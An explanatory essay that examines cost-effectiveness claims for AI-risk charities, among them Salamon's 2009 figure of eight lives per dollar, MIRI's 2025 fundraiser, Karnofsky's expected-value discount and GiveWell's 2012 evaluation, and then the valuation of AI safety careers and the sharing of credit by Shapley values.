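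A more skeptical reader argued that the claim of eight lives per dollar has a low prior probability and needs a lot of evidence. Sketchy arguments for extreme conclusions are usually wrong, the reader said, so anyone who wants to act on this one should explain why it is different. The same reader guessed that even unlimited funding would lower the total risk by only about 1%. Someone replied that small efforts have large effects in plenty of possible worlds, and that hardly anyone could be so sure that humanity has so little control over its future, but conceded that this was not an argument for supporting the Singularity Institute in particular.

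The two sides were closer on the size of the benefit than they sound. One percent of 7 billion people is 70 million lives. If saving that many cost $61 million, each dollar would still save more than one life. If it cost $10 billion, each life would cost about $143. Nobody in the discussion had the evidence they needed about the cost of reducing the risk.

### The dispute over a shortened quotation

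In September 2013, Alexander Kruel, a blogger who often criticized the institute, published a list of numbers about it. The institute had by then changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). One entry, attributed to Salamon, read "8 lives saved per dollar donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute".

Defenders objected that Salamon had never said this, because she had spoken of "$100 of funding" without naming a recipient. One of them argued that she was estimating the value of a good outcome from advanced AI, and that MIRI's research was only one possible route to it. Kruel had also left out her warning. Others pointed to the recording, in which she states the figure while a slide shows it, and said it could not be dismissed as a casual remark.

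Kruel's wording was inaccurate because it added a recipient that Salamon had not named. But his reading was natural, since Salamon worked for the institute and ended the talk by recommending it to donors. Sympathetic readers made the same connection. The defender in 2011 applied the figure to the institute's budget, and the earlier forum post's writer took the 7% to be the chance that the institute's work would save the world. The complaint about the omitted warning is fairer, but anyone who restores the warning should also restore the remark about robustness that followed it.

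Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, said that Kruel's version lacked important context, then quoted Salamon's remark and disagreed with it, because he didn't think the estimate was anywhere near that robust. Salamon agreed. She said that the issue seemed more complicated to her than it had in 2009, that her estimate of what a donation achieves was now "lower (though still high)", and that she would no longer call a particular calculation robust. She did not give a new number. One defender called this a retraction and its absence from Kruel's list a misrepresentation, but Salamon made the comment in response to the argument that his list had started.

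To their credit, both of them gave up a claim that favored their own cause, but they did so four years late and only after a hostile blogger had publicized the figure. Before Salamon responded, a reader who had never seen the estimate retracted asked whether Muehlhauser's disagreement with it was MIRI's official position. The reader was told that MIRI hardly had official positions, only the opinions of individuals. This is normal for a research group, but it means that an estimate can circulate among donors for years without anyone at the organization being responsible for correcting it.

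A harsher critic said the exact numbers did not matter. The critic's objection was that Salamon had taken figures "out of thin air" and multiplied them into a self-serving result, and that she now led an organization that charged people to learn clear thinking. Another participant pointed out that in 2009 the philosopher Peter Singer was saying $200 could save a life, and GiveWell expected one health charity to do it for under $1,000. Both figures turned out to be too low. Overconfident estimates were therefore common in the movement, including among people with nothing to gain from AI risk. But data from actual programs showed that the health estimates were wrong. No such data existed for Salamon's estimate, and she lowered it only because she had thought about it more.

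### MIRI's 2025 fundraiser

At the end of 2025, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years and asked donors for $6 million. It gave no estimate of lives saved per dollar. At the 2009 rate, $6 million would save 48 million people. MIRI based the target on its finances: it had $10 million, expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, and wanted two years of spending in reserve.

MIRI began its case for the work by claiming that superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone if anyone built it with anything like current techniques. It then reported that Yudkowsky and its president, Nate Soares, had written a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and that millions of people had watched their interviews. It also said members of Congress had told MIRI that the book had a valuable effect on their thinking. A donor can check the book's sales but not these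 private remarks. MIRI added that it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence and that it planned to hire someone to measure which arguments work.

The appeal again included matching funds, this time $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which MIRI said it would receive only if donors matched it. This is a stronger claim than the one in 2011, at least for MIRI's own budget. The effect on AI safety as a whole could be smaller, since the fund might otherwise have given the money to a similar organization.

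The fundraiser also bears on the 30% in Salamon's calculation. MIRI worked mainly on technical research until about 2022, then turned to warning the public. If MIRI is right that superintelligence built on present knowledge would kill everyone, the research of 2009 has not yet produced the safeguards she hoped for. MIRI's book describes today's AI systems as "grown, not crafted", which sounds much more like the messy world than the clean one. MIRI alone spent more than $40 million from 2019 through 2025. At eight lives per dollar, that should have lowered the chance of extinction by over four percentage points, but MIRI's description of the danger shows no sign of such progress. This is a reason to doubt that Salamon's figure was too low, though it doesn't refute her. She thought current work would more likely than not fail to save us, and the risk might have been even higher without MIRI.

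One reader of the appeal asked which past projects had been "home runs", which had failed, and what each had cost. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee giving his own opinion, named the book and MIRI's early theoretical research as clear successes. He thought a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. He said that MIRI tries unusual things that each have a small chance of working, and that donors who want a specific, known product should give it less.

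This is unusually frank, and it spares donors a made-up number. It also gives them little basis for comparing MIRI to other charities, and Sabien admitted that he could not offer analogies to help an outsider judge its future projects. He did say that MIRI's staff seem to be "pretty calibrated" about their projects' chances of success, meaning that projects they rate at 20% succeed about a fifth of the time. Donors could check that if MIRI published the forecasts alongside the results.

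## GiveWell's discount for extreme estimates

Donors without such forecasts still have to decide how much weight to give a figure like eight lives per dollar. GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued in *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)* (August 2011) that donors should adjust every estimate toward a prior, and adjust rougher estimates more.

### Why an unbiased estimate can still mislead

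Karnofsky argued against donors who multiply several guesses together, decide the result is as likely to be too low as too high, and treat it as the true value. He had met many people who concluded in this way that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best, because "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough.

In his clearest example, a donor of this kind would have to prefer a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to an old one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The website BeerAdvocate avoids this mistake by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site's average of 3.66. Three five-star reviews then give a score of 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 give 4.70.

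The imaginary reviews are a prior, and BeerAdvocate had no formal reason for choosing ten of them. Karnofsky recalled that changing the number had dramatically changed the site's rankings. A prior for charities is harder to set, because nobody knows how much good the average charity does, or even which charities to average. David Barry, a reader commenting on GiveWell (2011), showed how much such choices matter. He supposed that the top 5% of charities treating a certain parasitic disease save a life for $100 or less. If the middle 95% of them differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, a typical one saves a life for about $4,500. If they differ by a factor of 10, the figure is about $260.

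Karnofsky also saw a problem with incentives. If most donors gave to the charity with the highest estimate, a charity would do best to say that it worked on the most valuable kind of program and to hide details that might show it was achieving less than the theory predicted.

GiveWell's work had made him skeptical of high estimates, because the more closely its staff examined one, the more unwarranted optimism they found. Later in 2011, GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* reported major problems in one of the most prominent sources of cost-effectiveness estimates for foreign aid.

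### The formula

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky. In the simplest version, the donor's prior for the value of an action is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. One unit is therefore the typical spread in how much good different actions do. Someone then estimates that an action is worth X, with a normal error of standard deviation s. Bayes' rule gives an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by one over its variance:

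adjusted value = (0 × 1 + X × 1/s²) / (1 + 1/s²) = X / (1 + s²).

This is the same correction that Smith and Winkler proposed for the optimizer's curse, with the spread of true effects set to 1.

Karnofsky applied the discount to a claimed value X so rough that the right figure "could easily be 0 or 2X". The error s then equals X, so the adjusted value is X / (1 + X²).

| Claim (X) | Weight on the estimate | Adjusted value |
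|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 10 | about 1% | about 0.1 |
| 100 | about 0.01% | about 0.01 |

Raising the claim from 10 to 100 makes X ten times larger but its weight a hundred times smaller, so the adjusted value falls to a tenth of what it was. Under this prior, nearly all actions are worth between −2 and 2, and an estimate that could easily be off by 100 barely helps the donor place an action within that range. The adjusted value therefore ends up near the prior mean of 0, which does not mean the donor has learned that the action is bad.

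The adjustment can be severe for an estimate as high as Salamon's eight lives saved per dollar. If one unit is a life saved per $1,000, roughly GiveWell's standard at the time for international health charities, her estimate is 8,000 units. If the error is as large as the estimate, the adjusted value is 1/8,000 of a unit, or one life per $8 million. Had she claimed only one life per $1,000, with an error just as large in proportion, the adjusted value would have been one life per $2,000.

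Some donors who distrusted high estimates multiplied them by 10% or 1% to be safe. Karnofsky thought such discounts only looked cautious. A donor who gives Salamon's figure a 99.99% chance of being worthless is still left with an estimate of 0.8 units, or one life saved per $1,250. The same discount is too harsh on modest claims, because it cuts a claim of 10 units to 0.001, while the formula gives about 0.1.

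### When a bigger claim earns less

The adjusted value falls only because Karnofsky assumed that the error grows as fast as the claim. If the error stays at 3, the adjusted value of a claim of X is X/10, so it is ten times as high for a claim of 100 as for a claim of 10. If the error is the square root of the claim, the adjusted value is X / (1 + X), which rises toward 1 as X grows.

An error that grows with the claim is realistic for a figure that someone gets by multiplying guesses. But such errors are easier to describe as factors, which means working with the logarithm of the value. Suppose the median charity saves a life per $1,000, true cost-effectiveness typically varies by a factor of 10, and Salamon's estimate could easily be off by a factor of 100. Applied to logarithms, the formula shrinks her claim from 8,000 times the median to about 6 times, or one life for roughly $170. A claim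 a thousand times higher would shrink to 24 times the median, so the bigger claim still ends up with a higher adjusted estimate. Karnofsky said that his analysis extends to logarithms, and it does, but a bigger claim then ends up with a lower adjusted estimate only if it is also likely to be wrong by a bigger factor.

So the same estimate comes to one life per $8 million or one life per $170, depending on assumptions a donor could make without much thought. Both are far from eight lives per dollar, but a donor choosing between Salamon's cause and mosquito nets should prefer Salamon's only if the figure is $170.

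Better evidence raises the adjusted value in either version. In the first, a claim of 10 with an error of 10 is adjusted to about 0.1. Ten independent estimates of 10 would raise this to 0.9, and a hundred would raise it to 5. Karnofsky therefore put much more weight on conclusions supported by several unrelated lines of analysis.

With this discount, applicants no longer gain by naming a higher number, and an organization with only a rough estimate would do best to claim exactly 1. But an organization that claims 10 could still raise the donor's adjusted estimate from 0.1 to 5 by persuading the donor that its error was 1 and not 10. A donor who relies on the applicant's own account of its uncertainty is therefore as exposed to exaggeration as before.

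### Thin tails and smallpox

Yudkowsky objected to one of Karnofsky's charts, in which the prior has a mean of 0, the estimate is 10, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The formula gives 5, which is very unlikely under both the prior and the estimate. He thought that people who find a conflict this large should admit they are confused instead of computing a compromise. Another reader took the charts to be artificial examples that show the adjustment at a glance.

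Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-founded the charity Giving What We Can, agreed that donors should adjust their estimates, for the same reason that we expect someone who scores 150 on one IQ test to score lower on the next. But he thought a normal or log-normal prior was wrong for cases like Pascal's mugging. Even for health programs, he considered the log-normal only a useful approximation, because some programs do harm and others save more money than they cost.

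The problem is that a normal distribution has thin tails (the far ends), so extreme values are almost impossible. The table compares it with an invented fat-tailed prior, in which the chance that an action is worth at least X is 1/X².

| Value of at least | Chance under the normal prior | Chance under the fat-tailed prior |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 9 |
| 10 | 1 in 10²³ | 1 in 100 |
| 100 | 1 in 10²¹⁷⁴ | 1 in 10,000 |

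The eradication of smallpox is the standard example of an extraordinarily valuable action. Suppose it was worth only 10 units. A donor with the normal prior would initially give this a 1 in 10²³ chance. If there is even a one-in-a-billion chance that fraud or a basic mistake would produce the same records, that explanation is more than 100 trillion times as likely as a real success. The donor would have to conclude that smallpox had not gone away. Critics reasonably call such a prior dogmatic, and its holder resembles Yudkowsky's victim under the torn sky. The problem doesn't show up in Karnofsky's formula because it assumes that errors are normally distributed too, which leaves no room for fraud.

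A LessWrong commenter claimed Carl Shulman had shown that GiveWell would have argued against funding smallpox eradication. Shulman, who had earlier made the case to Karnofsky that AI risk was an important cause, replied that he had actually said the example priors would more or less have ruled out big historical successes. He expected Karnofsky to see that as a problem too. He thought the historical record "devastatingly falsified" a normally distributed prior for charities.

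Shulman thought that even a log-normal prior had strange implications, such as ruling out humanity's long-term survival. If humanity has a vast future and people today can affect its chances, then some of their actions are astronomically valuable, so a prior that practically excludes such actions also practically excludes such a future. He added that the example priors were too narrow even for Karnofsky, since enough evidence could convince Karnofsky. He also thought Karnofsky's real intuitions gave too much weight to a feeling of absurdity.

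Even with the fat-tailed prior, bigger claims are worth less unless they come with better evidence. Suppose each claim is either exactly right or worthless, and the evidence for it is always 50 times more likely if it is right. A claim of 10 is then worth about 3.4, a claim of 100 about 0.5 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.05. With equally strong evidence, bigger claims are also worth less under any other prior that falls faster than the leverage penalty, which falls as 1/X. But with the fat-tailed prior, evidence a hundred times stronger would make the claim of 100 plausible, while with the normal prior no obtainable evidence would.

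### What Karnofsky was defending

Karnofsky had written from the start that he trusted his intuitions more than the formula. In the discussion at GiveWell he added that most of his arguments did not depend on a normal or log-normal prior, though he rated such a prior more highly than Ord did as an approximation for existential risk. Amodei said that he had meant the mathematics only to show that literal estimates are misleading, and that using it for a precise calculation would be much harder. The smallpox objection therefore barely weakens the advice to prefer better evidence, but it does undermine the claim that an extravagant appeal deserves almost nothing, since the size of the discount comes from the shape of the prior.

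GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* argues that any model might be flawed, so someone who doubts a model should not accept an extreme probability from it. On this view, giving a debatable claim less than one chance in a million is usually a sign of extreme confidence.

Karnofsky answered that evidence can easily overcome a low initial probability. If someone picks a random whole number between 1 and 10¹⁰⁰, each number starts with a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, yet a listener will readily believe the number that the person announces. This is true because a liar would have no special reason to announce that number, but an organization that exaggerates does have a reason to claim high leverage.

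In 2013 a critic argued on LessWrong that a discount could turn charities working on existential risk from good investments into bad ones only if the donor's prior was extreme. Karnofsky replied that he rejected only those charities that relied on the size of the stakes without making a strong case for their impact. He wrote that a vast possible benefit neither disqualifies a charity nor shows that it is a good one. He thought he and the critic probably disagreed about whether MIRI had made a strong enough case.

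Salamon's figure illustrates how strong the evidence would have to be. She estimated that AI risk research has 8,000 times the leverage of a charity that saves a life for $1,000, so the research is the better choice if her estimate has more than a 1-in-8,000 chance of being right. Under the fat-tailed prior, that chance starts at 1 in 64 million. The evidence would therefore have to be about 8,000 times more likely if the estimate is right than if it is worthless. Three independent pieces of evidence, each 20 times more likely if the estimate is right, would be enough. That standard is demanding, but people often meet it in ordinary life, for instance when they recognize a friend in a foreign city.

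### The 2012 evaluation of the Singularity Institute

Readers had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the institute, and in 2012 Karnofsky explained at length why GiveWell did not plan to recommend it. His colleagues agreed with that conclusion, but he took sole responsibility for the arguments.

Karnofsky first considered the institute's plan to develop a theory for building "Friendly" AI, an extremely powerful system whose goals would be in harmony with human values. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof that the design was safe, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He thought a "tool" such as Google Maps, which shows the user a route but doesn't drive the car, would be much safer than an "agent". The institute seemed to him to assume without argument that advanced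 AI would be an agent. He also thought the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly AI was more than 90% likely to prove irrelevant.

Karnofsky concluded that the institute's research would most likely have no effect, and that any effect it did have would increase the risk. If a project is more likely to cause a catastrophe than to prevent one, appealing to the number of lives at stake only makes the project look worse.

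In a section titled "But if there's even a chance …", Karnofsky responded to an argument he often heard from the institute's supporters. They said its goal was important enough to deserve money even if its arguments were weak, its staff were less capable than one would like, and its chance of success was tiny. He called this a form of Pascal's mugging and referred readers to his two posts from 2011.

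He then listed the evidence he had looked for and not found. He thought the institute should have been able to win more impressive endorsements, given how much was at stake in its claims. Its supporters pointed him to Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, but he had not seen either publicly endorse its specific views. Their talks at the Singularity Summit made him suspect that both disagreed with those views. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to expect safety to come from transparency and strong institutions.

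Karnofsky also said the institute lacked what he called feedback loops, ways for an organization to find out whether it is succeeding. Apart from goals such as a new website or more papers, the institute had not committed to any clear measure of progress. He suggested that it seek endorsements from people who were not already sympathetic, or develop harmless innovations that could succeed commercially. Its supporters often credited its staff with unusual insight into rational thinking. He thought the best evidence of this would be objectively impressive achievements, such as successful businesses, prestigious awards or clear innovations, but he saw too few of them. He was also troubled by the theft of $118,803 from the institute in 2009, about 22% of that year's budget, and by how little the institute had said publicly about the case.

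These tests are useful because the institute could not pass them just by writing a more ambitious appeal. But an endorsement from a leading AI researcher would mostly support the view that the danger is real, and a profitable product would mostly show that the staff are competent. Neither would show how much an extra dollar reduces the risk. A group could also do excellent theoretical safety work without ever having a product to sell.

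Karnofsky argued that withholding money from the institute would probably serve its mission better than giving it. Donors who cared about existential risk could put their money into a fund with "existential risk" in its name and make grants from it later. He thought this would be better "through incentive effects alone", even setting aside his worry that the institute's research was dangerous. The money would remain available to the cause and the institute would have a reason to improve, though he did not want it to lose all its funding.

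The incentive works only if the institute knows about the money and what it has to do to get it. Karnofsky helped with the second condition by promising to read up to 50,000 words of official replies and saying that better achievements or endorsements might change his mind. A single donor who quietly kept $100 would have had no such influence. Waiting also has a downside if the danger is close, and Karnofsky's argument depends on his view that funding this group was probably not urgent. GiveWell also had its own interest in where donors gave, having told a reader in early 2012 that the amount of money it moved to its top charities was crucial to its influence.

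### How the institute replied

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, read a draft before publication. He replied that some of the complaints were correct, especially those about past competence, and that the rest were mistaken but the institute had never clearly explained why in writing. He said he was working on both problems. Karnofsky counted this reply significantly in the institute's favor because it made improvement more likely. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky both published longer responses later that year.

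Yudkowsky had already rejected the tiny-chance argument in a 2011 comment on the GiveWell post. He said he had repeatedly told colleagues to stop appealing to small probabilities of large impact. People who could not argue for at least a medium probability "shouldn't bother". He thought such appeals were a way to shut down debate, so a listener could reasonably suspect that further debate would go badly for the speaker. He considered AI an emergency with a large probability of an enormous impact, and thought any sensible plan for the world's philanthropy would spend at least $10 million a year on Friendly AI.

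One reader asked what people should do if they thought the institute's chance of success was small. Yudkowsky said that they should look for another project with at least a medium chance of helping, or else give to whichever group seemed most competent. Another reader complained that Yudkowsky had never given a probability of the institute succeeding, even when asked directly. The complaint is fair, because a large probability that AI will transform the world doesn't show how much one organization can change the result.

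Yudkowsky did correct one exaggeration in the same discussion. He had written that it was impossible to overstate how much things change when a cause gets more money. He deleted the line because it was false, noting that one could overstate the change by claiming that one dollar would "CHANGE THE LAWS OF PHYSICS". In a later discussion, he said he would disown any argument for MIRI that gave Friendly AI no more than a 1-in-2,000 chance of saving the world, because he did not take on long-term projects with odds that low. Salamon's defender in 2011 had used the same figure, but only for one year's extra budget.

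Karnofsky agreed that the institute's leaders rejected the argument, but he later recalled that most of the supporters he met had relied on it. This helps explain why Matthews had heard the argument so often, even though Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that the movement seldom used it. An organization can sincerely reject a bad argument and still receive money from people who believe it.

### What had changed by 2016

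By 2016 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that had grown out of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he announced that AI risk would be a major priority that year. He called it an outstanding opportunity because the problem was extremely important, few people were working on it, and progress seemed reasonably likely. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that he had gone from a skeptic of such work to an advocate.

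Karnofsky's biggest change was in how he explained the silence of experts. In 2012 he had assumed that AI researchers knew of strong arguments against the institute's views and did not bother to state them. His longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, describes why he gave up this assumption. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people in the field and found that most of their colleagues were not interested in the question or were afraid of looking unserious. Then Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, whose message seemed to Karnofsky much like the institute's, but clearer. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack the book. Instead it received a great deal of praise, and the prominent researcher Stuart Russell agreed that giving AI the right values was a real problem. A conference on AI safety in early 2015 convinced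 Karnofsky that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist.

He also lost confidence in his main argument. No AI researcher he came across defended the distinction between tools and agents. The recent success of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results, suggested that agents might be easier to build than tools. During 2015 he changed his mind about how soon AI might transform society.

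Almost all of this was a change in his view of AI and of the experts, which bears on whether the danger is real and whether others were already dealing with it. He had said in 2012 that impressive endorsements might change his mind. To some extent they did, but they supported taking the problem seriously and didn't vouch for the institute's ability to solve it.

Evidence of influence mattered less. According to Open Philanthropy's account, the effective altruism community had drawn attention to AI risk, which Karnofsky now counted as a real accomplishment. MIRI had become more focused and better run. Karnofsky called his change of view about the community's accomplishments "moderate rather than drastic" and thought it was too early to judge the long-run effect of most of its work. He did not estimate how much any organization had reduced the risk per dollar.

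Karnofsky had also become more hopeful about speculative projects in general. When he studied the history of philanthropy, he found more great successes than he had expected, and many had come from careful reasoning with little feedback. In the 2011 formula, this is like widening the prior. If the typical spread of true values is 10 instead of 1, a claim of 10 with an error of 10 is worth 5, up from 0.1. A donor can therefore value the same appeal fifty times more highly without learning anything new about the applicant.

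He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, a colleague with close ties to the community, and considered whether his friends had influenced him, but judged this a minor factor. He did not retract his objection to relying on tiny probabilities. He had come to believe that key MIRI staff did not rely on them and generally tried to show that the scenarios they feared had a probability of at least 1% or 10%. He still thought it unwise to bet on an idea merely because it seemed logical and had no obvious flaw. For people with little time to investigate, he thought it highly defensible to keep giving to GiveWell's top charities.

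## Credit for careers and hires

Once large grantmakers were willing to fund AI safety work, the field needed people as well as money. Groups that recruit, advise or train researchers claim leverage through other people's careers. If one more researcher lowers the risk of catastrophe, the group that turned that person into a researcher also lowered it. The size of the claim depends on how valuable the career is and how much of it the group caused.

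### The value of one more career

In 2023 Nikola Jurkovic published rough models of what a career in AI safety achieves, measured in microdooms. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe, so averting one saves, in expectation, 8,000 of the 8 billion people alive today.

The main model starts with 350 people in the field and supposes that an ideal workforce of 100,000 would cut the risk by 20 percentage points. The benefit grows with the logarithm of the workforce, so each tenfold increase in people adds about 4 points. A curve that starts at zero and reaches 20 points at 100,000 people is

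risk reduction = 20 points × ln(1 + n) / ln(100,001),

where n is the number of workers. Going from 350 workers to 351 adds 0.0049 points, or 49 microdooms, which is the figure Jurkovic reported. The answer shrinks almost in proportion as the field grows.

| People already in the field | Microdooms averted by one more career | Lives saved in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | 49 | about 400,000 |
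| 1,000 | 17 | about 140,000 |
| 3,500 | 5 | about 40,000 |

By one estimate, AI safety fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, so the bottom row is probably the most relevant to someone starting now. Its figure of 5 microdooms is still very large. If a career costs $4 million in salary, that comes to about $100 per life saved, a fiftieth of what Jurkovic assumed GiveWell's top charities need to save one.

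The shape of the curve accounts for much of this. A straight line from zero to the same 20 points gives 2 microdooms per career whatever the size of the workforce, while the logarithmic curve gives 49 at 350 workers. The logarithmic curve also implies that the first person ever to work on AI safety lowered the risk by 1.2 percentage points, and that the first 350 people achieved half of what 100,000 could. The size of the ideal workforce has little effect, since raising it to 10 million lowers the result from 49 to 35.

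Jurkovic also tried a Pareto distribution, in which a few people do most of the good. It assumes that the 350 workers have together removed 10 percentage points of risk, and that the top 10% of them account for 90% of that. Dividing 10 points by 350 gives a mean of 286 microdooms per person. Jurkovic puts the median worker at 31 and the 90th percentile at 269, so more than nine in ten people fall below the mean. An exact Pareto curve with these inputs gives a lower median, about 25, and a lower 90th percentile, about 118. A training program that multiplied its number of graduates by 286 would probably be claiming far too much, unless it had trained one of the few people who do most of the good. It would also be using an average over everyone in the field, while in the main model the next person adds only 49.

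Jurkovic called the models "extremely naive and simple" and noted that they assume a risk from AI above 20%, but still concluded that one more professional averts at least one microdoom, worth $40 million at $5,000 per life. That minimum comes from the inputs, since every version assumes the field can remove 10 or 20 percentage points of risk. If 100,000 people could remove only 0.2 points, the logarithmic model would give half a microdoom. One reader added that most research has little value, that someone else might have done it later anyway, and that its effects usually fade.

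### What organizations say a hire is worth

Employers might seem better placed to value a career, because they know what their staff do. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to effective altruists, asked them in two surveys. In 2017 it asked leaders from 17 organizations, including MIRI and Open Philanthropy, how much money they would have needed to accept that a typical recent hire had been unavailable, to them or anyone else, for three more years (*What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?*). In 2018 it asked how much they would need if the person had to stop working for three years (*What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism*).

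| | Median, 2017 | Mean, 2017 | Median, 2018 | Mean, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior hire | $1.0 million | $7.6 million | $3.0 million | $7.4 million |
| Junior hire | $250,000 | $1.2 million | $450,000 | $1.05 million |

A few very large answers raised the means. Without one outlier, the 2017 mean for senior hires falls to $3.6 million. In 2018, nine of the 27 answers about senior hires were $10 million or more. That year 80,000 Hours also asked what Open Philanthropy should pay to add one person who could get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI. The median of 18 answers was $2.5 million.

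80,000 Hours had an interest in high answers because its product is career changes. Three of its staff also took part each year. But it published strong warnings too. The 2018 report recommended against "updating very much" on the hire values, though it said the results suggested "huge value" in readers finding out whether they would suit such jobs.

After a public debate about the figures, 80,000 Hours considered four explanations in *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019). It thought the answers were quite likely wrong. Most respondents seemed to have spent only a couple of minutes on the question. They may have wanted to make their staff or their own work look valuable. They may also have vividly pictured losing a colleague without thinking of all that a few million dollars could buy. 80,000 Hours also noted a bias in the other direction, because saying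 that a hire is worth millions implies that donations achieve little by comparison and might put donors off.

Another explanation is that good candidates really are worth far more than the next best. Suppose that supervising any hire takes $100,000 of a manager's time. A candidate who produces $150,000 of value then adds a net $50,000, five times the $10,000 added by one who produces $110,000.

The organizations may also have found it easy to raise money. A group that already has all the money it can use would need a very large sum to give up anything it values. A $3 million answer could therefore mean that another $3 million would do little good there, though a donor may take it as proof of high leverage. Finally, keeping an employee saves the cost of finding a replacement, so the figures overstate the value of hiring someone new.

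80,000 Hours did not know how much each explanation contributed, and advised job seekers, funders and employers not to rely on the precise numbers. The hiring record gives some reason to doubt the higher figures. The 20 or so organizations together had only 20 to 40 openings a year and usually accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. If a new junior employee were worth $450,000, the organizations would probably hire faster, unless finding and training that person used up most of the gain.

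A later survey shows how much the answer depends on the comparison. In Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey*, 25 people at a meeting of effective altruist leaders answered three versions of the question. These are the mean values.

| What the organization or movement gains | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| Its first-choice applicant in place of its second choice | $88,737 | $455,278 |
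| A typical hire in place of an empty post | $272,222 | $1.45 million |
| A person of that caliber who joins the movement for life | $2.04 million | $7.31 million |

For a junior hire, the last value is 23 times the first. The first row is the relevant one for an applicant who wants to know what taking a job would add. A recruiting group can use the last row only for people who would otherwise never have joined. Rethink Priorities concluded that a project which recruits one such junior person a year would seem to warrant a budget of $2 million. Many of the respondents worked on building the movement, so they were in effect pricing their own output. Rethink Priorities warned that respondents found the questions hard and had only 30 minutes for the whole survey.

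*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* reports a much lower figure. A blogger asked readers with experience in AI alignment how much money in the hands of a good grantmaker would be as valuable as one more graduate of a program like MATS, which pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with mentors. The median of the 50 usable responses was $125,000 per researcher, though the range was wide. Anyone who accepts both this figure and Jurkovic's 49 microdooms must also accept that the grantmaker's next dollar, spent on ordinary grants, saves about three lives, which is not far below the eight in Salamon's 2009 estimate.

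One commenter pointed out that the blogger's rounded figure of $100,000 was four or five times what it costs to add one person to a MATS class, which makes adding someone look like a bargain. Another replied that the last person admitted is usually weaker than the typical graduate. Most participants had also spent dozens or hundreds of hours beforehand on reading and other programs, which somebody else had paid for.

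### How one career can be claimed three times

Marius Hobbhahn's path to founding the AI safety group Apollo Research shows how several parties may have contributed to one outcome. According to *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026), a post by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, someone handed him Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university. Years later he began safety research with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. He then took part in MATS, concluded that nobody was testing AI models for deception, and started Apollo to do it.

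Suppose the book, the grant and the program were each necessary for him to found Apollo. The fund, MATS and whoever gave him the book can then each truthfully claim all of the counterfactual impact of his career, so their claims add up to 300%.

*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* explains why this is not a contradiction. Each claim compares the real world with a different one in which only that party is missing. What the three achieved together is the difference between the real world and one without any of them, and that difference is one Apollo. Each claim is correct by itself, but adding them counts the same Apollo more than once.

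The mistake can be expensive for donors. Suppose three groups each spend $20,000 on a career change worth $50,000, and the change wouldn't happen if any one of them dropped out. Each group can report $2.50 of benefit for every dollar it spent, but a donor who funds all three has paid $60,000 for something worth $50,000. Nobody has lied, and an audit of any one group would confirm its figure. Political campaigns have the same problem when several groups claim credit for the same policy change.

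An 80,000 Hours staff member replied in an online discussion that this rarely happens in practice, because another group would often have stepped in. The staff member said the organization seldom claimed more than 30% of the credit for a career change, and usually assumed it had only brought the change forward by six months to four years. If a 40-year career starts two years earlier, the adviser has added about 5% of it, so credit for 49 microdooms falls to about 2.5. But 80,000 Hours still has to guess how long the person would otherwise have taken, and a donor can hardly check that guess.

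### Shapley shares

*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) proposes dividing the credit with a method from game theory devised by Lloyd Shapley. The parties are treated as arriving one at a time, and each is credited with the value its arrival adds, averaged over every possible order of arrival. If three groups are all necessary for a career change, the change happens only when the last one arrives. Each group is last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third of the credit. In the example above, each group is credited with $16,667 of benefit for $20,000 of spending, which correctly shows that the three projects together lose money.

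The Shapley method also works when counterfactual claims add up to too little. If two newsletters reached the same student and either alone would have been enough, neither made a counterfactual difference, so their claims add up to 0%. The method gives each of them half the credit. Sempere uses the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented independently. Counterfactual claims also fall short in Jurkovic's logarithmic model. If all 350 workers claim 49 microdooms each, their claims add up to about 17,000, but the field's total in the model is about 102,000. Organizations have less reason to publicize this kind of error, since it makes them look less effective.

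Hiring is a mixture of the two. Suppose an organization has one opening and seven equally qualified applicants who would otherwise be idle. The job gets done only if the organization exists, so its counterfactual impact is 100%, while each applicant's is zero. The organization adds nothing if it arrives first, which happens in one order out of eight, so its Shapley share is 87.5%. Each applicant gets about 1.8%. (Sempere gives 85.7% and 2.4%, which are the right figures for six applicants.)

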